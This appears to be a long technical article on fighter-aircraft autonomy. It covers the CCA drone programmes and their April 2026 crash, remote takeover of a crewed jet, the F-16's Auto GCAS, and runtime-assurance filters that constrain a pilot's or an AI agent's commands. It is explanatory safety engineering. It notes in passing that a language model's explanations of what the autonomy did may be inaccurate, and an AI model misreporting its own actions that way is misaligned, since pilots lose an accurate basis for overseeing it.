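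The best-known claim of a capture concerns an American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone that Iran put on display in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the link to trigger the drone's return procedure, then used false navigation signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. Nobody has settled the matter in public, and a stealth drone's navigation ought to be harder to deceive than a small helicopter's. Still, the sequence is plausible, and it shows a weakness in any lost-link plan, since an enemy who can trigger the plan by jamming and can guess the route home knows where the aircraft will be.

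### Who commands the American CCAs

The two American CCAs started with opposite approaches to remote control. General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A from a ground station in August 2025, an approach it described as "crawl, walk, run", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Anduril chose not to develop a ground control station for take-off and landing. Its engineering chief for the aircraft, Jason Levin, thought developing one would be "a step backwards", as reported in Defense One's *Anduril blames CCA delay on push for 'semi-autonomous' first flight* (2025). The decision delayed the aircraft's first flight.

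Anduril says the YFQ-44A "was not designed to be a remotely piloted aircraft", in a statement carried by European Security & Defence. It places the operator "on the loop" but not in it, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril's YFQ-44A successfully completes first flight test*. If the software misbehaves, the operator therefore cannot fly the aircraft by hand and can only give the same software other orders. General Atomics took a more familiar approach, but the difference had narrowed by February 2026, when the YFQ-42A was also taking off and landing at the push of a button, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). In that month's test of Collins's mission software, a person at the ground console switched the autonomy on.

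The operators do not have to be pilots or engineers from the manufacturer. In April 2026 the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how front-line squadrons might use CCAs, flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a series of sorties that the unit flew with the base's test wing. The War Zone's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test That Could Accelerate Its Fielding* reports that the unit's members used a rugged laptop to load the mission plan, start the taxi and take-off, and give the jet new tasks in flight. Operators can take a laptop to a bare airstrip where nobody would build a ground control station.

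The Air Force wants fighter pilots to command the drones in combat. Pilots practised first with the MQ-20. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command one over the Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The equipment also included GRACE, a computing module that makes it easier for engineers to add software to the F-22, according to The War Zone's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. The drone used new data links and software-defined radios, whose signals engineers can change by reprogramming. L3Harris supplied them, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*.

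Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) flew beside crewed fighters during the summer of 2026, but the fighter pilots did not control them until October. An F-22 pilot then gave a single YFQ-44A what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", and the jet's software chose the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso. In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and through tactics for air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The YFQ-42A, now named Vengeance, has since fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

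A pilot who gives orders at this level has to know how the software will interpret them, which may vary from jet to jet. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, at least 150 in all by the end of the decade, and bought the mission software separately. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins are competing to supply it, and the Air Force expects to choose one in summer 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the experimental unit, has said that the different software and aircraft are "not equal". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that he wants pilots to be able to ask a language model after a flight what the autonomy did and why. Accurate explanations would help pilots learn how the autonomy behaves, but a language model's explanations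 may be inaccurate.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed soon after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss. In its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), the company reported that there were no injuries and that it had paused flight tests the same day.

General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the crash together. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for the CCA prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change,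 and on 21 May, 45 days after the crash, the company announced that the YFQ-42A was flying again.

General Atomics' statement doesn't include the size of the error, but such an error is dangerous just after take-off. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the speed an aircraft needs to leave the ground grows with the square root of its weight. If the software calculates a weight 10% below the true one, the take-off speed it sets will be about 5% too low. The aircraft then flies closer to its stall speed while it is too near the ground to recover from a stall.

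The position of the centre of gravity determines how strongly the nose resists being moved. In a stable aircraft it lies ahead of the point where extra lift acts when the nose rises, so the extra lift pushes the nose back down. If the autopilot is set up for a gap of 20 centimetres between the two points and the real gap is 10, the restoring force is half the value used in its calculations. The same movement of the tail surfaces then swings the nose too far, which can start an oscillation or a stall.

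This was probably an ordinary software error. The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission autonomy, or "AI pilot", as Air & Space Forces Magazine explains in *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Engineers can trace such a miscalculation to particular inputs and formulas, correct them and repeat the case that failed. A learned agent has no equivalent formula to correct, so engineers would have to retrain it or limit what it can do. Retraining might change its behaviour in situations where it had previously flown well, so they would have to test those again too.

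Ordinary software is easier to repair, but the YFQ-42A had been flying for seven months when this error destroyed one. Fixed rules don't protect an aircraft if they start from a wrong number. Even an excellent AI agent might not have saved the jet, because its commands pass through the same autopilot. One crash can't show which kind of software fails more often, but it does weaken the assumption that a program is a safe fallback just because it is simple. A program that takes over from an incapacitated pilot will need the correct weight and balance without warning, after both have changed because the aircraft has burned fuel and perhaps fired missiles.

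Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the crash played no part in the decision to buy both aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He also said the response to the crash supported a policy of accepting risk in testing rather than in operations. That policy is reasonable for a jet with nobody aboard. Engineers developing a takeover system for crewed fighters could follow it only by doing the riskiest tests without a pilot, which an aircraft such as the QF-16 would allow.

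### Could a remote operator rescue a crewed fighter?

Operators on the ground already fly the QF-16, a converted F-16 fighter. Taking over remotely from an incapacitated pilot is harder because the need arises without warning, and the operator may be doing something else.

The jet in the earlier example, in a 30-degree dive, loses 125 metres of height every second. Suppose the aircraft takes 10 seconds to establish that the pilot isn't responding, and a ground operator needs 20 more to notice the alarm, read the display and act. By then the jet has fallen 3,750 metres. If it started at 6,000 metres, it still has room to pull out, but from 3,000 metres it would have hit the ground six seconds earlier. These reaction times are invented, but even an operator who was twice as fast would be a poor defence against a low-altitude dive, so software on board has to make the first recovery.

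After that, a person on the ground could be very useful for finding out which runways are open, clearing other traffic and talking to doctors. The operator could send orders such as "hold here" or "land at this base" instead of flying with a stick, if the fighter carried software able to carry them out. Orders also require less data than flying by hand. Video good enough for landing by hand takes a megabit per second or more, whereas Link 16, the standard NATO data link, carries roughly 30 to 115 kilobits per second in its usual modes, which is ample for the orders but too little for the video.

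The fighter would still need equipment that an ordinary one lacks. A remote order would have to reach the flight controls, so a radio that only displays messages to the pilot isn't enough. VENOM's kit connects an onboard AI agent to the controls, including the auto-throttle, and remote orders could use a similar connection. To land the aircraft, the software would also have to lower the gear and work the brakes. The aircraft would need antennas that keep contact when it banks, and it would have to report its fuel, its faults and who has control.

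A wingman might be a better rescuer than a ground operator. The shorter radio link is harder to jam, and the wingman can see whether the other jet is burning or its pilot is slumped forward. A pilot can already direct another aircraft from a single-seat cockpit using the F-22's tablet, but so far that aircraft has been a drone designed to accept commands.

The strongest reason to leave out such a link is that an enemy could use it to seize control of a fighter that otherwise has no remote controls. Designers could reduce the danger by making the aircraft ignore remote orders until its own software had classified the pilot as incapacitated. Even then, it would accept only a short list of orders, none of which could release a weapon or fly the jet into the ground. An attacker with a stolen key might still send the aircraft to the wrong airfield. The fighter would also need a plan for losing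 the link, since a pilot is most likely to be wounded where jamming is heaviest. That plan could not include crashing in an empty area, a drone's last option, because the pilot would still be aboard.

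## Automatic ground collision avoidance when a pilot does not respond

Since 2014, American F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It can act in a low dive when there is no time for a remote operator to step in. It follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out.

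### A blackout over Arizona

On 5 May 2016, a trainee from an allied air force, call sign Ocho, was practising combat manoeuvres in an F-16 from an Arizona squadron. The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was flying a second F-16. Ocho passed out after rolling into a hard turn that reached 8.4 g, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016).

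With nobody flying, the turn became a dive, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. O'Sullivan radioed "two recover" as it passed 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000, while an automatic voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". At about the third radio call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the speed it had been falling, it would have dropped 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

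Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes Ocho's later meeting with the test team at Edwards Air Force Base. Ocho remembered waking to the word "recover", being confused for about a second, seeing the ground coming up fast and starting to pull. By then the aircraft had already begun to recover automatically. Nobody can say whether Ocho's own pull would have come soon enough.

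### Why warnings were not enough

In an accident known as controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot notices the danger too late or not at all. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012), these accidents accounted for a quarter of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over the previous forty years and were the leading cause of death in those aircraft.

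The Air Force first tried to prevent ground collisions with warnings. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to understand it and act, so it often sounds when the pilot already has control of the situation, and pilots learn to ignore it. Other pilots miss the warning because they are overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Griffin and colleagues also report that neither total nor recent flying experience predicted these crashes, and that extra training did not prevent them. An automatic system doesn't need a pilot's reaction time, so it can wait to act until a pilot could no longer avoid the collision.

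### From the map to the pull-up

Auto GCAS first uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the jet on a digital map of ground heights, which the pilot loads before take-off, as Air & Space Forces Magazine explains. The earliest version, from the mid-1980s, instead used a radar altimeter, which measured the height above the ground directly below but could not detect a mountain ahead. Engineers switched to the map in 1992.

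The software then scans the relevant part of the map. In straight flight, this is a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft, and in a turn, the fan bends into the turn. In a steep dive, the software scans an octagon because the aircraft could pull out in any direction. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each. If a strip contains ground at 310, 420 and 365 metres, the software uses 420. This reduces the terrain to a simple side view that a modest computer can check quickly.

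The system then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started at that moment. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) divides this path into a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, what it is carrying and its available thrust.

The software compares the predicted path of a recovery begun now with a side view of the ground, with a safety buffer added. If the path clears the buffered ground, the software leaves the pilot in control and repeats the calculation with fresh data. When the path first touches the buffered ground, there is no time left to wait, and the software requests a recovery, which engineers call a fly-up.

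The flight control computer then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls 5 g. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

For these steps, the software uses the position and motion of the aircraft, the shape of the ground and the health of its own equipment, so it does not need to determine whether the pilot is conscious. A pilot who has passed out, is staring at a radar display or has lost track of which way is up in cloud can put the aircraft on the same path, and the software performs the same recovery in each case. Diagnosing unconsciousness first would require sensors on the pilot, a rule for doubtful cases and time to interpret the readings, and Ocho had only a few seconds.

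### How much height a recovery needs

A short formula gives the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive:

height lost = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

V is the speed in metres per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), n is the load factor during the pull, γ is the dive angle below the horizontal, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the height lost before the aircraft is flying level. It assumes that the wings are already level, that the speed stays constant and that the full load factor is reached at once.

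Take a jet diving at 60 degrees and 250 metres per second, with a 5 g pull:

- V² / g = 62,500 / 9.81 = 6,371 metres
- (5 − 0.5) / (5 − 1) = 1.125, and its natural logarithm is 0.118
- height lost = 6,371 × 0.118 = about 750 metres

The jet loses another 250 × sin 60° = 217 metres of height for each second of delay before the pull. If it is upside down and rolls upright at 180 degrees per second, the roll alone takes a second, and the jet loses about that much height during it. The real loss would be somewhat greater, because the load factor takes time to build and the nose may keep dropping during the roll.

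Speed matters more than a delay of this size. The height lost in the pull-out grows with the square of speed, so at 300 metres per second instead of 250 it is about 1,080 metres. Pulling 9 g would reduce the loss in the original dive to 386 metres, but the manoeuvre has to suit a pilot who may be unconscious and so unable to tense their muscles against the g-force. Skoog lists keeping the recovery within the pilot's physical limits among the objectives of the flight tests.

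### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions

The engineers ranked the requirements for Auto GCAS. The system must first do no harm, then avoid impeding the pilot's mission, and last prevent collisions. When two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority, so Auto GCAS stays inactive if a recovery might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the job.

This order makes sense because a 5 g pull at the wrong moment can kill. If the inertial navigation system failed and indicated that an upright aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS would roll the aircraft onto its back and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, monitoring software checks that each component is still sending signals and that the numbers are plausible, and it blocks recoveries if a supporting system has failed. The part that commands the manoeuvre runs in the flight control computer, which has backup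 channels. Other parts can run on less protected equipment because the monitors check them.

Hobbs and colleagues add that the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could make the aircraft hit the tanker, or during landing, when every normal approach looks like a collision with the ground. It must also stay inactive when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, since pulling harder could stall it.

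These exclusions leave gaps in which an unconscious pilot has no protection. The largest begins when the pilot lowers the landing gear, which puts Auto GCAS on standby. Several air forces that fly the F-16 also asked for protection during landing. Griffin and colleagues report that a study found an automatic go-around hard to integrate and likely to trigger when pilots did not need it. They proposed a separate automatic landing function instead.

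Researchers outside the programme have found it difficult to reproduce all of the system's capabilities together. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), no unclassified study offers a complete design that avoids nuisance activations, stays within the aircraft's limits and adapts in real time. Avoiding a hill is a standard control problem, but the higher-priority requirements depend on details of the particular aircraft and its equipment.

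### How late is late enough?

A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention that the pilot did not need. Fighter pilots deliberately fly fast and low and dive at ground targets when attacking them, so a system that intervened in every such dive would be useless in combat.

To find out how late a recovery had to be, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. Each pilot started an aggressive recovery at the last comfortable moment, then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The anxiety ratings helped the researchers identify runs on which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

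The researchers measured the results in time instead of height. "Time available" is how many more seconds the pilot could have waited and still just missed the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds as the threshold for a nuisance recovery. A recovery that starts with less time available is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The formula above turns this into heights. The table assumes flat ground, level wings, 250 metres per second and a 5 g pull.

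| Dive angle | Last height at which a pull-up works | Height with 1.5 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 210 m | 400 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 1,075 m |
| 90° | 1,420 m | 1,800 m |

Auto GCAS has to act between the two heights in each row. A single fixed height would not work for every dive, because a system set to act at 1,000 metres would intervene unnecessarily in the 30-degree dive and too late in the vertical one. The gap between the two heights also has to allow for errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted manoeuvre. In the 60-degree dive the gap is 325 metres, so a 100-metre error in the height of the ground would take up almost a third of it.

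The normal mode can be too cautious for low flying, so pilots can switch to a minimum mode with smaller buffers, which interferes less but also provides less protection.

### Who has the last word

Pilots are adamant about having final authority over their aircraft, so the test team initially let them override a recovery at any time. A document published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog of NASA as saying that the team reconsidered because a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of altitude during a hard fly-up. In the worked example, the delay alone would account for 65 metres (about 213 feet), and a push in the wrong direction would add to that loss.

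The F-16's recovery software can cancel out some of the pilot's inputs, but the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list still let the pilot interrupt a manoeuvre, choose the level of protection and turn the system off. This is a compromise, because an alert pilot may know something the map doesn't contain, but a confused pilot could use the same control to defeat the system.

Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes a companion function, the pilot-activated recovery system, which rights the aircraft on command. It can help pilots who realize they are disoriented, but an unconscious pilot cannot activate it.

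### Winning over the pilots

Pilots could switch Auto GCAS off, so it could save them only if they left it on. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards about what had persuaded them to trust the system. The main reason was that it did not interrupt them without cause. They also liked the manoeuvre because they had been trained to do the same thing, rolling level and pulling 5 g. A more complex escape path, such as a climbing turn through a gap between two hills, might lose less height but would be harder for a pilot to recognise as a rescue.

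The display also helped by showing two arrowheads that move towards each other as a recovery gets closer, so the pull does not surprise the pilot. The pilots had also seen the system work. By 2009, according to Skoog, it had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries on its research F-16 with over 40 evaluation pilots, and in 1995 it had prevented the loss of that aircraft. In the next series of tests, testers planned to dive at a real peak in the Californian desert with a margin of at least four seconds, then cut it to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping whenever the crew felt uncomfortable.

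Fifteen test pilots are a small sample. They had more contact with the system and its engineers than squadron pilots would, and they were used to unproven equipment. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how low they can go. The 1.5-second criterion assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had the system.

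Both doubt and cost delayed Auto GCAS. Engineers demonstrated it on a standard F-16 in 1998, but installing it across the fleet would have required expensive new hardware. Upgrades between 2000 and 2005 added that hardware for other reasons, so Auto GCAS then needed only software. During the delay, in 2001, Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their F-16 flew into the ground. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, who later commanded George's squadron, said an automatic fly-up could have saved them.

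### The record

By August 2016, less than two years after the system entered service, Keithley counted four pilots saved. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives the most recent dated count, 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, the latest in July 2020, so one of the aircraft must have had two people aboard. Two undated web pages give slightly higher counts. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

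Counting a "save" means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. That judgement is sound for a dive like Ocho's, but some of the other pilots might have pulled up in the last second. The totals also combine unconscious pilots with distracted and disoriented ones, so they don't show how often Auto GCAS has rescued someone who could not fly.

The laboratory also states that controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. It accounts for a much smaller share of F-16 aircraft lost, 26% according to Lockheed Martin, probably because pilots eject from many of the other crashes but have no reason to eject when they don't notice the ground. The 26% describes the risk before Auto GCAS, since it was already in use when *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) announced that the system was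 about to enter service.

Lyons and colleagues explain that engineers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. The 98% is therefore a design figure, not a success rate measured in service, which would require a count of failures as well as saves. Together, the two figures imply that Auto GCAS could have prevented about 74 of every 100 past F-16 deaths. This estimate does not cover pilots lost to enemy fire.

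### Newer and older aircraft

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule. By 28 July 2020, 92% of the US Air Force's and Air National Guard's F-35As had loaded software capable of running it, according to Asia Times, and it had not yet saved an F-35. The lack of saves is not evidence against the system, because the collisions it prevents are expected to be rare. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions during the fleet's whole service, and Lockheed Martin expects it to protect more than 3,200 aircraft. Together, these figures imply roughly one prevented collision for every 120 jets.

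The flight control computers in older F-16s used analogue circuits and had no software to update. Griffin and colleagues describe a workaround that adds digital cards in spare slots and combines the recovery commands with the pilot's stick and pedal signals before these signals reach the analogue circuits. Those circuits stabilise the aircraft as before, so engineers did not have to certify them again.

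The US Marine Corps has developed an equivalent for its older F/A-18 Hornets, the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System. It warns the pilot first and begins a recovery if the pilot does not respond. The system cannot move the Hornet's manual throttles, so the recovery must use the engine power the pilot last set. Two test squadrons flew it on 64 flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 to check for nuisance activations over desert and mountains. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports only minor anomalies and a rollout due to begin in 2026.

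Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) described plans to install Auto GCAS on the US Navy's newer Super Hornets and Growlers, which then had only ground collision warnings. A Growler had hit the ground near Mount Rainier in October 2024, killing both crew. The Navy said in budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy is now about to start installing the system.

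### Avoiding other aircraft

An unconscious pilot can also hit another aircraft. Mid-air collisions accounted for about a quarter of the US F-16 fleet's operational flight accidents, according to Griffin and colleagues, and they are most likely in practice dogfights. Like the ground system, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) predicts paths and intervenes late, without having to determine why the pilot hasn't turned away.

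Avoiding another aircraft is harder to calculate than avoiding the ground, because terrain is fixed and mapped, whereas another fighter may turn at any moment. Auto ACAS considers nine escape manoeuvres, since relying on one, such as pulling up, might take the aircraft into the other one. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait until only one would still work and then fly it, which leaves the pilot in control for as long as possible. Nuisance activations are also a greater problem, because pilots in a dogfight pass close to each other on purpose.

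A jet avoiding another aircraft could fly into the ground, so engineers have combined ground and air collision avoidance into one system, Auto ICAS, which takes the terrain into account when avoiding other aircraft. Lockheed Martin cites a projection that the collision avoidance systems would save 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over 15 years. In its account of the congressional report, the Air Force Research Laboratory described Auto ICAS as close to entering service. The evidence for Auto ICAS therefore comes from tests and forecasts, whereas Auto GCAS has already prevented crashes.

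### Crashes outside its reach

Many of the fatal crashes that supporters of Auto GCAS cite happened in aircraft without it, so they show a need for the system. But Auto GCAS may be unavailable when a pilot needs it, because it is supposed to stay inactive when a system it depends on has failed. On 8 December 2020, Captain Durwood Jones was flying an F-16C at night in Michigan when it lost satellite tracking data. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* says that Jones tried to fix the problem by realigning the navigation system in flight. The jet crashed in a forest and Jones died. The accident was a failure of Auto GCAS only if the aircraft carried a working one, but it shows that a pilot can lose reliable navigation and need rescuing on the same flight. Jamming could create the same combination in war.

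The system protects a flyable aircraft only from terrain on its map, so it also does nothing about a missile, an engine fire or an empty fuel tank.

Auto GCAS flies the aircraft for only seconds. In the 60-degree dive, the 5 g pull takes a little over six seconds. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot, even if the pilot is still unconscious. Ocho woke in time to take over. A pilot who is badly wounded or short of oxygen might not, and the jet would then be climbing with nobody flying it.

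If the jet later noses over into another dive, Auto GCAS can pull it up again. But a standard F-16 has no auto-throttle, so nobody adds power during the climb, and the system does not activate below a minimum speed. Even if every recovery worked, the jet would fly on until its fuel ran out, because Auto GCAS cannot fly it to a runway. Lowering the landing gear would also put the system on standby.

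## Safety filters that limit what a pilot or an AI agent can command

Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft out of a dive whatever caused it, so a similar system could also catch an AI agent's mistakes. That is the purpose of runtime assurance, the simpler program that would correct the neural network's commands in the Have Leash test. It can also supervise a human pilot.

Engineers need a safety filter because nobody can check a learned agent completely before it flies. If a neural network has 16 inputs and testers try only ten values of each, there are 10¹⁶ combinations to test. A computer that tried a million of them every second would need more than 300 years.

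Runtime assurance checks the agent's commands instead of the agent itself. It relies on a backup manoeuvre that engineers understand well, such as a level turn. Many times a second, a computer predicts the path the aircraft would take if it followed the agent's latest command for an instant and then flew the backup manoeuvre. If that path stays within the limits, the aircraft carries out the command. Otherwise, it immediately begins the backup manoeuvre, which the previous check has already shown to be safe from that point.

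An aircraft that starts with a safe backup manoeuvre therefore always keeps one, however bad the agent's commands are. Engineers can also retrain the agent without repeating the proof for the filter. That would help a programme such as ACE, where engineers kept changing the agent between flights. But this holds only if the prediction is accurate and the aircraft can fly the backup manoeuvre.

### Switching and blending

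Auto GCAS is a switching system, in which either the pilot or the recovery manoeuvre has full control. Engineers can therefore test each separately, but the change between them is abrupt. If an agent keeps trying to fly along a boundary, a switching filter will repeatedly pull it away and hand control back.

A blending filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup's and increases the backup's share as the aircraft approaches a limit. The pilot keeps some control and can fly along the edge of the permitted area. But the mixture may be a command that neither controller would have given. If the pilot wants to pass a mountain on the left and the backup would pass it on the right, the average leads straight into the mountain. The backup must have full control before that happens.

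Both kinds of filter need a measure of safety. Engineers use a safety function, h, which is positive inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a minimum altitude,

h = altitude − minimum altitude

If several limits apply, h is the smallest of their values, after engineers have put them on comparable scales.

A control barrier function is a safety function that a controller can always keep from falling too fast. In its simplest form, the rule is

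rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

where a is a constant that the engineers choose. If a is 0.1 per second, a jet 1,000 metres above the minimum altitude may descend at up to 100 metres per second. At 100 metres above, it may descend at only 10, and at the limit it may not descend at all. A jet that always obeys the rule gets ever closer to the limit but never crosses it.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to build a filter that finds the safe command closest to the one requested. In simulation, the filter kept an aircraft away from other aircraft and inside a geofence, a boundary defined in software.

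The rule can require a manoeuvre that the aircraft can't perform. If *a* is 1 per second, the jet could be descending at 100 metres per second when it is 100 metres above the limit. It would then have to slow its descent by 100 metres per second every second, which takes a pull of about 11 g. Molnar and colleagues point out that capping the command at what the aircraft can manage, or relaxing the rule, loses the formal guarantee. They adjusted their controllers to keep the commands reasonable in the simulations, and left the general problem for later work.

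### A turn that is always available

Guardrails, the filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, starts from a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly. This is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to the left or the right, whichever is shorter. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn has a load factor of 2 g and a radius of about 2,350 metres, and it takes about 37 seconds (π × 2,350 / 200).

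A jet that flies straight at a geofence and then turns away gets one turn radius closer before it is flying parallel to the fence. If the turn radius is about 2,350 metres, a jet 2,000 metres from the fence is still inside it but can't avoid crossing it by turning at that radius. If the jet approaches at 30 degrees to the fence, the same turn brings it only about 315 metres closer, so 2,000 metres is enough.

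Being inside the limits at this moment is therefore not enough. Guardrails simulates the backup turn over a fixed period and finds the smallest margin along the way:

predicted margin = smallest value of h during the backup turn

It also checks that the aircraft will finish the turn by the end of the period. The safe set consists of every combination of position, heading, bank and other measurements that passes both checks. From any of these combinations, the backup turn keeps the aircraft inside the limits.

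Guardrails then mixes the commands:

k = (1 − λ) × k_desired + λ × k_backup

λ = exp(−β × max(0, h))

Here k is the command sent to the aircraft, and h is now the predicted margin rather than the present distance from the limit. λ is the backup's share of control, and β is a constant that sets how early the backup begins to act.

In this example, the jet is flying straight at the geofence, and β has an invented value of 0.005 per metre. The pilot commands a roll rate of 40 degrees per second towards the fence, and the backup commands the same rate away from it. The table leaves out the time the jet needs to roll into the turn.

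| Distance from fence | Predicted margin | λ | Resulting roll command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,350 m | 1,000 m | 0.007 | 39° per second towards the fence |
| 2,450 m | 100 m | 0.61 | 9° per second away from it |
| 2,350 m | 0 m | 1 | 40° per second away from it |

At a predicted margin of 139 metres, the two commands cancel out and the jet does not roll. At smaller margins, the backup command outweighs the other. When the margin reaches zero, the backup has full control, and by definition the backup turn is safe from there. The blended command doesn't have to produce a good manoeuvre, because the proof depends only on what happens at the edge of the safe set.

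Many filters based on control barrier functions also have to calculate how h changes with each part of the aircraft's state, then solve an optimisation problem. Guardrails needs neither step, which makes it practical for aircraft models, which have many variables. An earlier version stopped a small quadcopter flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour without letting it cross a geofence.

### Pushing against the limits

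Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the X-62A made five test flights with Guardrails. The pilot tried to break the limits, and the jet passed all 14 test points. According to Singletary and colleagues, this was probably the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

The simplest tests limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. In these tests, Guardrails capped the command instead of blending. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g, the measured load factor exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Engineers could fix this by capping the command slightly lower, but even the easiest limit depended on the model's accuracy.

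For the altitude tests, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor. The jet stayed within both limits, and the pilot always kept some control authority. When the pilot turned away from a limit, the backup's share of control fell quickly.

The pilot kept pushing down at the floor for nearly a minute, and the jet bounced gently. As it sank, the backup gained control and raised it, which gave the pilot enough control to push it down again. A smaller β would make the filter firmer near the limit but also make it interfere earlier, and Guardrails already began to act quite far from the floor. The team accepted the bouncing to preserve the pilot's control.

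In a geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried aggressively to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but the guardrails resisted.

The hardest tests combined the limits. In one, the jet reached the altitude floor while avoiding the geofence for a second time. The pilot pulled hard to climb, and Guardrails allowed the climb but held the command to 4 g. Guardrails had earlier banked the jet to 75 degrees, where level flight takes 3.9 g. At 80 degrees, level flight takes 5.8 g, so the jet could not have stayed above the floor for long within the 4 g limit. A filter can enforce several limits together only if some manoeuvre satisfies all of them, even though each may be sensible by itself.

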